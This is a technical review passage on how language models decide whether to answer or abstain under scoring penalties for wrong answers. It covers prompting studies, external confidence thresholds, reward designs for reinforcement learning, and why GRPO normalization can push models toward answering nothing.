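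Answering every question can be the right policy at the lower end of that range. A model that gets 90% of its answers right earns an average of 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at a penalty of 5. It loses 1.6 points per question at a penalty of 25 and 9.1 at a penalty of 100, where it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Models that reason at length before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others.

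Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Their prompting experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't vary how the 11 models had been trained. The models in the *Nature* study had also gone through modern post-training, yet they did respond to the rubric, though not enough.

A model might ignore a penalty because it fails to detect that its answer is doubtful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by asking ten models to state their confidence with each answer. The penalties again went up to 100, and the questions came from GPQA, school arithmetic and Humanity's Last Exam. Abstention stayed low at every penalty. Stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is correct because a larger penalty doesn't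 make an answer less likely to be right.

On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% when a wrong answer lost 10 points or more. With a 10-point penalty, answering is justified only at a confidence of at least 91%, yet the model kept answering. At these penalties, the share of questions on which a model's decision to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence ranged from 12% to 62% across the ten models. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain, which made almost no difference.

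A model can score poorly even when its decisions agree with its stated confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement, 62%, largely because its stated confidence, which averaged 85%, was often high enough to justify answering. Most of those answers were wrong. The models on this benchmark both overestimated their chances of being right and answered when their own estimates favored abstaining.

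### Gambling on boxes and gambling on answers

To follow a scoring rule, a model must find its best answer, estimate the chance that it is right, and decide whether answering is worth the risk. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tried to find out where this process fails. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four-option questions from MedQA, MMLU and GPQA, and told them the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal.

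In the most extreme version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could never gain points under that rule, but the six models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a plain gamble among four boxes under the same rule, reworded in 100 ways, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could work out that the bet was bad, but mostly failed to apply that reasoning when they also had a question to answer.

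Wu and colleagues next separated the steps. One prompt asked for an answer, another asked how likely that answer was to be right, and a third gave the scoring rule and asked whether to submit it. The table shows average scores for the six models per hundred GPQA questions, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one:

| Instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| No mention of scoring | −366 |
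| Scoring rule stated | −347 |
| Scoring rule stated, with all three steps listed in one prompt | −343 |
| Each step in a separate prompt | −131 |

Stating the rule raised scores by only 19 points, while splitting the task into separate prompts raised them by more than 200. Listing the steps in a single prompt hardly helped. With separate prompts, the models much more often calculated the expected value of answering. GPT-4o reached the best score, rising from −321 with the rule stated to −5 with separate prompts. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved a great deal, but all three models still scored below zero.

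The models made the opposite mistake when the penalty for errors was small. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, a blind guess among four options gains 1.25 points on average, so there is no reason to refuse any question. The models still refused some, and separate prompts lowered their average GPQA score. One model's output shows how this caution can arise. It put its confidence at 95% with a penalty of 8, so answering was worth 0.55 points on average, but it concluded, much as a loss-averse student might, that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. A single output can't show how often models reason this way.

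Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, removed the arithmetic by giving models a confidence threshold directly. The models first answered four-option questions with no chance to abstain, which gave a measure of confidence that the possibility of abstaining could not affect. In a later phase, the instructions told them to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it and submit it only if the rating exceeded the threshold.

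*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that large models abstained more as this threshold rose but did not follow it exactly. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. The likeliest answer to a four-option question has a probability of at least 25%, so a model with consistent probabilities would never abstain at a 10% threshold. Kumaran and colleagues changed one model's confidence by altering its internal activity, and its abstentions changed as a result. So confidence influences whether a model abstains, even if the model doesn't compare it correctly with the stated threshold.

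### How the wording of the option changes abstention

A rubric that tells a model when to abstain also reminds it that abstaining is allowed. If abstention rises after an evaluator adds a rubric, the reminder alone may be responsible. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used one prompt to request stated confidence, announce payoffs for answering and abstaining, and stress truthfulness and humility. After the models declined questions, the researchers made them give a best guess on those questions.

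Zong and colleagues used the guesses to check that the models were not simply refusing more questions whether or not they knew the answer. The prompt reduced the share of the models' answers that were false, and the extra abstentions were mainly on questions they would have got wrong. The prompt therefore improved the models' choice of which questions to answer, without retraining.

The tested models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. A rational model would also respond more to the reward. With a penalty of 1, raising the credit for an abstention from 0 to half a point raises the probability of being correct needed to justify answering from 50% to 75%, while adding half a point to the penalty raises it only to 60%. But a model could still be reacting to the existence of a reward and ignoring its size.

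Dongsun Moon, the independent researcher who wrote *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026), varied the wording and the threshold separately. The main experiment used four small open models, OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, at three stages of post-training each. These 12 versions answered short factual questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. On 500 of the questions, Moon compared these instructions:

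| Instructions | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| Open rubric with a 75% threshold | 20% |
| The same rule stated as a penalty of 3 points | 24% |
| The same rule in a sentence: answer only if more than 75% sure | 10% |
| The same rule with the points for each outcome spelled out | 35% |
| Open rubric, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| No rubric, but an instruction to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know | 55% |
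| No rubric, but a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| Open rubric with that line | 91% |

Four ways of stating the same rule produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%. An instruction that didn't mention points produced more abstention than any of them. Adding the line about "I abstain" to the rubric raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but this increase alone doesn't prove that the models had started to follow the rubric.

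These models did not abstain more often when the stated penalty rose. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, even though the stated penalty for an error rose from 1 point to 9. Abstention with the line was already 93% at the lowest threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four of the other models that Moon tried abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

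The extra abstention still improved scores. Without the line, all 12 versions lost points at a penalty of 3, between 23 and 108 per hundred questions. With it, they averaged a gain of about 3 points per hundred. They answered only 9% of questions but got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. The line made the models similarly cautious at every threshold, and fairly selective about what they still answered. An evaluator who tested only the 75% threshold could not have told whether the models were following the stated threshold or just abstaining more whenever the line was present.

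### Questions answered only under the stricter rule

Averages can hide contradictory decisions on individual questions. A student who leaves a question blank when an error loses 1 point has no reason to answer it when an error loses 9. Moon looked for this reversal by asking each question with stated thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. As the threshold rises, a compliant model may switch from answering to abstaining once but should never switch back.

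Decisions broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. The check works even if the model is poorly calibrated or lacks knowledge, as long as the stated threshold doesn't change the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A stricter note could conceivably change that estimate, and random variation would also cause some reversals, so Moon does not treat the percentage as a failure rate. Passing the check proves little, since a model that abstained on every question would also pass.

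Another experiment told the models how likely each answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it. Moon showed each version 50 of its own earlier answers, stated each answer's chance of being right (70%, for example), added the open rubric and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At stated chances from 60% to 85%, a model that follows the rubric gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. At 20%, 40% and 95%, it makes the same decision under both thresholds.

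Moon measured how much the higher threshold reduced the models' tendency to give the answer in cases where it should change their decision, then subtracted any reduction in cases where it should not. A model that followed the threshold perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0. A gradual response centered on the right thresholds would score about 0.2, but the 12 versions averaged 0.04.

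When the prompt described a quiz without giving an actual question and answer, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions reached 0.30 to 0.51. The six larger models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* had shown the same weakness, handling boxes better than exam questions. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 showed it partly because they gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

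Two models with about 14 billion parameters did much better when given the probability. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers, with the "I abstain" line in place, increasing the threshold from 50% to 90% raised their abstention rate by only about three percentage points. A good result on the simplified task therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions on real questions.

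Moon's 12 main versions have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest models in the study have 32 billion. These models are much weaker than frontier models, which did abstain more at higher thresholds in the *Nature* study. On a set of 200 SimpleQA questions, none of the four final versions abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at a 75% threshold. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 3 answered 24 questions and got them all wrong.

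Gemini 4 Argon, which is newer than the models in these tests, has a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. This means it declines most questions it would get wrong, unlike the models that abstained on fewer than 1% of questions in 2025. But the rate was measured at one setting, so it doesn't show whether the model would answer more questions if errors were penalized less. An evaluator would have to test it at several stated penalties to find out.

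### Students and models facing the same rules

Waters's navy students reacted more to the existence of a penalty than to its size, and the small models responded even less to the size. Someone whose caution barely depends on the size of the penalty will be too cautious when it is small and too bold when it is large. The navy students and the six models that Wu and colleagues tested made both mistakes. Part of the apparent contrast between cautious students and bold models therefore comes from the choice of penalties. Exams usually deduct a quarter or a third of a point, where a calibrated candidate can err only by omitting too much. Researchers have tested models at penalties of 10, 25 and 100, where answering too much is by far the more likely mistake.

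The contrast remains when the penalty is the same. With a penalty of 1, the navy students left a third of their questions blank, while the models in *Honesty over Accuracy* typically declined to answer fewer than 1%. The questions differed in difficulty, so the size of the gap means little. But its direction fits the pressures on each group, since students may fear losing marks and heed warnings against guessing, while developers have mostly rewarded models for right answers.

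Students and models also need different remedies. Southampton students improved when researchers told them how many answers to withhold, and a timid student can often gain by answering everything. A model that answers everything needs a way to identify its doubtful answers, and a stronger warning may only make it withhold good and bad answers alike.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model can estimate its chance of being right but doesn't act on the estimate, a separate program can decide which answers to submit. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the program submits an answer only if the confidence exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase coverage, because any confidence above 90% is also above 50%.

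Wang and colleagues applied this method to the confidence their ten models had stated. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, it improved every model's score. They divide scores by 1 + L to make results at different penalties comparable, so a model that answers everything wrongly scores close to −1. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Qwen3-Next-Thinking's from −0.79 to −0.37.

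None of the ten reached zero, so declining every question would still have scored higher. Qwen3-Next-Thinking's stated confidence averaged 94% on questions it mostly got wrong, and a program that relies on such figures will submit many false answers. GPT-5-nano scored near zero because its stated confidence was lower, so the program withheld most of its answers. On GPQA, where the models' confidence was more accurate, the gains were smaller but most of the scores were positive.

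Moon asked the model, in a new conversation, whether its own answer was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true" as its confidence. Moon then corrected this confidence using a set of questions with known answers. If answers with a probability of 95% were right 70% of the time on that set, the program replaced 95% with 70%. It then compared the corrected figure with the threshold.

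The next table compares this external threshold with the line that limits replies to an answer or "I abstain". The figures are averages for the 12 small-model versions, and the scores are points per hundred questions:

| Threshold | Penalty | Answered with the "I abstain" line | Answered with the external threshold | Score with the line | Score with the external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
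| 50% | 1 | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% | 3 | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

Coverage now falls as the penalty for errors rises. The gain is clearest at the 50% threshold, where the line had made the models far too cautious and the program recovered many answers that were worth giving. At 75% the difference is too small to be sure of. A perfect selector, which submitted every right answer and no wrong ones, would have scored 47 at all three thresholds, so the corrected confidence still misses most of the possible gain.

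These results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the correction and test questions came from the same mixture. When Moon corrected the confidence on TriviaQA and then applied the threshold to PopQA, the program answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold. Its score fell below zero, about 28 points per hundred lower than the score with the "I abstain" line. When the correction was made on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, but at the 50% threshold it still scored about 21 points higher than the score with the line.

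A likely reason is that the same reported probability corresponds to different accuracy in the two collections. Answers rated as probably true may usually be correct on popular trivia questions but much less often on questions about obscure novelists. Without any correction, the external threshold did badly even on familiar material, losing about 40 points per hundred when set at 75%.

The correction does not need much data. For the released version of OLMo 3, 100 marked questions were too few to score better than declining every question at the 75% threshold, but 200 were enough, and 2,540 added little more. It is harder to ensure that those questions resemble the ones users will ask. A company whose chatbot answers questions about its own products can collect a few hundred of them and mark the answers. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't know in advance which subjects will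 come up, and would have to notice when users' questions no longer resemble the ones used for the correction.

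## Training models with a reward for abstaining

Developers can change the training reward so that a model learns from many graded attempts when an answer is worth giving. This changes the model, whereas a separate program that filters its answers does not. Most of this work uses a ternary reward, which has one value for correct answers, one for abstentions and one for wrong answers.

### One training step

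Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same question. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some other methods need a second network, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. *OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO avoids having to train and store a critic, and that DeepSeek later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1.

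Suppose the question is who designed a certain bridge. The model produces eight responses. Two name the right engineer, five name a wrong one, and one is "I don't know". A grader gives each response a reward. The training program then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

| Response | Number | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
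|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |

Under the ternary reward the average is −3/8, so the abstention's reward is 3/8 above average. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.86 gives an advantage of 0.44. Finally, the program adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage slightly more probable and those with a negative advantage slightly less probable. It limits the size of each update, then repeats the process with other questions.

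A reward for correctness alone gives the abstention the same score as the five errors, so the update makes all six less probable. Under that reward, if none of the eight responses is right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A ternary reward still favors abstaining over guessing in that case. But with five right answers, two wrong ones and one abstention, the average ternary reward would be +3/8 and the abstention's advantage −0.44, so the update would make abstaining less probable.

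### Choosing the abstention reward

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer −1. If a share p of the model's answers to a question are right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Abstaining is better when r is greater than 2p − 1, so the threshold for answering is

t = (1 + r)/2

To set a threshold of t, the developer uses an abstention reward of r = 2t − 1. A threshold of 75% needs a reward of 0.5, and a threshold of 90% needs 0.8. This is the penalty rule with L = (1 + r)/(1 − r), rescaled so that all the rewards stay between −1 and 1 however high the threshold is.

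In this calculation, p is how often the model is right on repeated tries, not how confident it is. Training therefore has one advantage over an announced penalty, which cannot deter a test-taker who is certain of a wrong answer. A model that keeps making the same mistake earns −1 each time, so if it ever abstains on that question, the update will favor abstaining. To benefit on questions outside the training set, the model must also learn to recognize similar mistakes.

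### Models trained for one fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the results for Llama when it could also read retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
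| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions it could not answer | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| GRPO, abstention scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| GRPO, ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The model trained with the ternary reward gave half as many wrong answers as the other version of GRPO, but also about four fewer right answers per hundred questions. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, the ternary model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model that lost a point for abstaining gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

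Right answers fell more for Qwen2.5 without documents, from 31% to 25%, while its errors fell from 48% to 9%.

Wei and colleagues also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and concluded that 0 was best. However, they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the measure that a reward of 0 trains a model to maximize. If the penalty were instead 3 points per error, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score about 3 points per hundred questions, and the model trained with a reward of 0 would score about −2.

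Giving the model extra information about its ignorance did not help. In one variant, abstaining earned a full point on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This lowered the ternary model's right-minus-wrong score from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels marking which questions the model could not answer went out of date as it learned.

Mohamadi and colleagues, who had found that frontier models mostly ignored stated penalties, trained a separate model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The scores below are points per hundred problems, calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers:

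| Training penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at that penalty | Score of the penalty-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88 | 88 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81 | 77 |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 74 | 66 |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 56 | 31 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 35 | −26 |

Training with a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one per hundred problems. Larger penalties brought smaller gains. The model trained with a penalty of 1 would even score slightly higher under penalties of 2 and 5 than the models trained with those penalties. Of the larger penalties, only 10 produced a clearly different model.

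The models abstained on suitable problems, at least on average. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the problems that each model usually declined to the penalty-0 model, which almost never abstains. It got 34% right on those declined at a penalty of 1 and 75% right on those declined at the highest penalty, 10. Both figures are below the accuracy above which answering scores better than abstaining, which is 50% at a penalty of 1 and 91% at a penalty of 10.

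Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward instead. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with rewards of 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
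| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

For questions with four options, a reward of −0.5 for abstaining is equivalent to the usual exam penalty, which gives no reason to abstain, and neither model did. At higher rewards, the same setting affected the two models very differently, and Granite eventually stopped answering. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

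Training can reward an abstention only if the model produces one. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", even when allowed to. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained, although its share of right answers rose from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues tried to solve this by first training Granite to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After GRPO with an abstention reward of −0.5, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Its error rate was eight percentage points lower than that of the version that never abstained, but its accuracy was 31 points lower. The trade would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did almost four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

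### One model for any stated penalty

A developer who trains a separate model for each penalty has to store and run them all. A single model that adjusted its caution to the penalty stated in the question would be more convenient, and researchers have tried to build one by varying the penalty during training.

In their work on behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) for an error. The trained model abstained about equally often at every threshold. It declined too many problems at a threshold of 0, where it should have answered everything, and still gave some wrong answers at a threshold of 1.

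Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The range of penalties may also have contributed, since the penalty for an error, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 1. A model that ignored the stated threshold would occasionally lose very many points for an error and could become cautious at every threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues used a narrower range, drawing the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The single model they trained with these varying penalties abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model that ignores the stated penalty effectively trains on the average penalty, which is 3.6 for this range. A model they trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one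 trained with varying penalties.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests whether linking the reward to the stated threshold makes a difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%. In one version, the penalty for an error followed the stated threshold. In another, the prompts still varied but the penalty always corresponded to 75%. The researchers also trained a selector, a copy of the model that estimates whether a finished answer is right and withholds it if the estimate is below the threshold. The table gives averages over the two test thresholds. A right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, and the scores are points per hundred questions:

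| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold, no training | 45% | 34% | 21% | −14.1 |
| Training with matching penalties | 22% | 6% | 72% | 0.9 |
| Training with a fixed penalty | 32% | 14% | 54% | −2.7 |
| No training, model's own confidence compared with the threshold | 16% | 5% | 80% | 2.4 |
| Trained selector | 26% | 4% | 69% | 4.2 |

Training greatly reduced errors, but matching the penalty to the threshold did not reliably help. Matching raised the score in two of three pairs of training runs and lowered it in the third. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points with matching penalties and 2.2 points with a fixed penalty. The selector did better than either version. Its three training runs took less than two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning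 runs in the study.

One possible explanation is that GRPO compares responses to the same question with each other. If all eight responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers each reward by the same amount, so the differences between rewards don't change and the update is the same at 60% as at 90%. The model learns about the penalty only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

Imitation avoids this difficulty, because the developer can show the model which decision to make at each threshold. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It also scored above zero at 40% and 60%, which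 were not in its training. At 75% it still did no better than a program that declined every question. This version also had more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so the extra thresholds may not account for all of the improvement.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train the model to state its confidence with every answer and apply the threshold afterwards. The model then doesn't need to understand penalties at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a reward that gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence, q:

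Right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

Wrong answer: −q²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score alone. The first term also rewards choosing the most probable answer, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, don't work in this combination. The logarithmic score subtracts the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With a point for correctness, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better by choosing an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

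Wu and colleagues turned to stated confidence after varying the threshold had failed. Their formula, which Damani and colleagues also used, averages the ternary reward over all thresholds, so a single training run covers every threshold without the noise of drawing one at random.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require information from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They then tested the model on held-out HotpotQA questions and on six other collections, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration errors are in percentage points:

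| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same, plus a separate model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Adding the confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. When the model trained only for correctness was instructed to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

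Good calibration does not guarantee good abstention. On HotpotQA, a right answer from the trained model had higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to imitate suitable confidence levels, two of the three versions gave 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers, so a threshold could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

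Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. They trained one model with the confidence reward and, for each penalty, withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below the corresponding threshold. It did about as well as their fixed-penalty models at penalties of 0 and 1. At a penalty of 10, it got 43% right and abstained on 55%, while the fixed-penalty model got 63% right and abstained on 34%. Both were wrong on about 3%.

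The confidence model probably lost so many right answers because it used a narrow set of confidence levels. Its abstention rate stayed at about 13% when the cutoff rose from 67% to 83%, so it must rarely have stated a confidence between those values. Raising the cutoff to 91% then removed a large block of answers. The model would need finer gradations of confidence near the top to suit a user for whom errors are very serious. For milder penalties, one confidence model is a reasonable substitute for several specialized ones.

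### New subjects and new wording

Learned abstention often carries over to new questions of a similar kind. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG but also tested them on three other sets of factual questions. With retrieved documents, the ternary reward reduced Llama's errors from 51% to 25% on Natural Questions, from 49% to 15% on HotpotQA and from 73% to 16% on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. Right answers increased on all three. But on MuSiQue, errors still slightly outnumbered right answers, so declining every question would have scored a little higher.

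Arithmetic was a harder test of whether the model had learned to abstain only when it couldn't answer correctly. Before training, Llama solved 83% of the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark. After training with the ternary reward, it solved 85% and abstained on 3%. The version trained to imitate "I don't know" responses to difficult CRAG questions abstained on 91% of the GSM8K problems, although the original model could solve most of them.

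Mohamadi and colleagues found good transfer from one kind of medical question to another. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, whose questions typically have about ten words, and tested it on MedQA, which uses patient descriptions of more than 100 words. With a penalty of 2, the model answered 21% of the MedMCQA questions and got 75% of those right. On MedQA it answered 26% and got 73% of those right, above the threshold of 67%. Both tests offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, so the format stayed much the same.

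Confidence training also transfers to other tasks, but less completely. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 3 points on that dataset and 21 points on other tasks. On unfamiliar subjects, it sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that contradicted one another. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics had about the same calibration error on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

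When the researchers tested the trivia selector from *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* on Natural Questions, it did better than the original model's confidence but still scored slightly below zero. This score may be too low, because the grading program rejected some correct answers that were missing from its list.

A model may transfer poorly because it has learned which questions are difficult in general rather than which ones it can answer. Moon found signs of this in OLMo 3, which chose questions to answer no better than a rule based on other models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to learn more about its own knowledge, since training on its own record worked better than training on another model's.

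New wording caused a much more abrupt failure. At a stated threshold of 75%, Moon's first trained version of OLMo 3 answered only 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that to more than 93%, even though the prompt still included the threshold. The version trained on four thresholds failed the same way. Users often ask for short replies, so developers need to test learned abstention with ordinary requests as well as training prompts.

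## Why abstention rewards can train a model to stop answering

An exam penalty doesn't change what a student knows during the exam, and a student who leaves a question blank can look up the answer afterward. In training, a penalty also affects what the model practices. The model's graded attempts are its only practice, and reinforcement learning can strengthen a right answer only if the model produces it. Suppose a model gets a question right 10% of the time when it answers. If it is asked the question eight times and always answers, there is a 57% chance that at least one answer is right and is reinforced. If it abstains 95% of the time, that chance falls to 4%.

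Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report this in *KARL* for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The model got 38.7% of held-out questions right before training. Training with a reward for correctness alone raised this to 56.3%, while a ternary reward of 1, 0 and −1 lowered it to 34.9%. Some loss is normal for a cautious model, but the ternary reward also cut short the learning that raised accuracy under the correctness-only reward. Abstentions rose rapidly in the first training steps as right answers declined, and in one setup the model ended up abstaining on every question. Once all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal toward answering.

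Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". They sorted groups of eight responses by content and found that most of the groups from which a model learns when to abstain contained only errors and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always gets a higher reward than answering.

### How normalization cancels the size of the penalty

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one, so a small penalty that should make abstaining only slightly better than a wrong answer favors abstaining as strongly as a large penalty would.

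Take a group of n responses, with *a* abstentions earning 0 and *e* errors earning −L. The average reward is −Le/n and the standard deviation is L√(ae)/n. The advantages are therefore

Abstention: (Le/n) ÷ (L√(ae)/n) = √(e/a)

Error: −(La/n) ÷ (L√(ae)/n) = −√(a/e)

L cancels out of both. With two abstentions and six errors, the numbers are:

| Penalty L | Abstention, average subtracted | Error, average subtracted | Abstention, after dividing | Error, after dividing |
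|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.0075 | −0.0025 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 9 | +6.75 | −2.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

On an exam, a penalty of 0.01 makes answering worthwhile above about 1% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile only above 90%, but both penalties produce the same update in this group.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the same cancellation occurs in any group with only two different rewards. The penalty still affects the advantages in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the abstention's advantage from 0.44 to 1.15.

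Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so that the model should answer whenever more than 5% of its attempts would be right. In groups with one abstention and seven answers, the abstention's advantage, averaged over the possible mixes of right and wrong answers, is positive until about 24% of the answers are right. This is because the abstention gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, when all seven answers are wrong, however small its reward, but a disadvantage of only about 0.25 when one is right. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the threshold would be exactly 5%.

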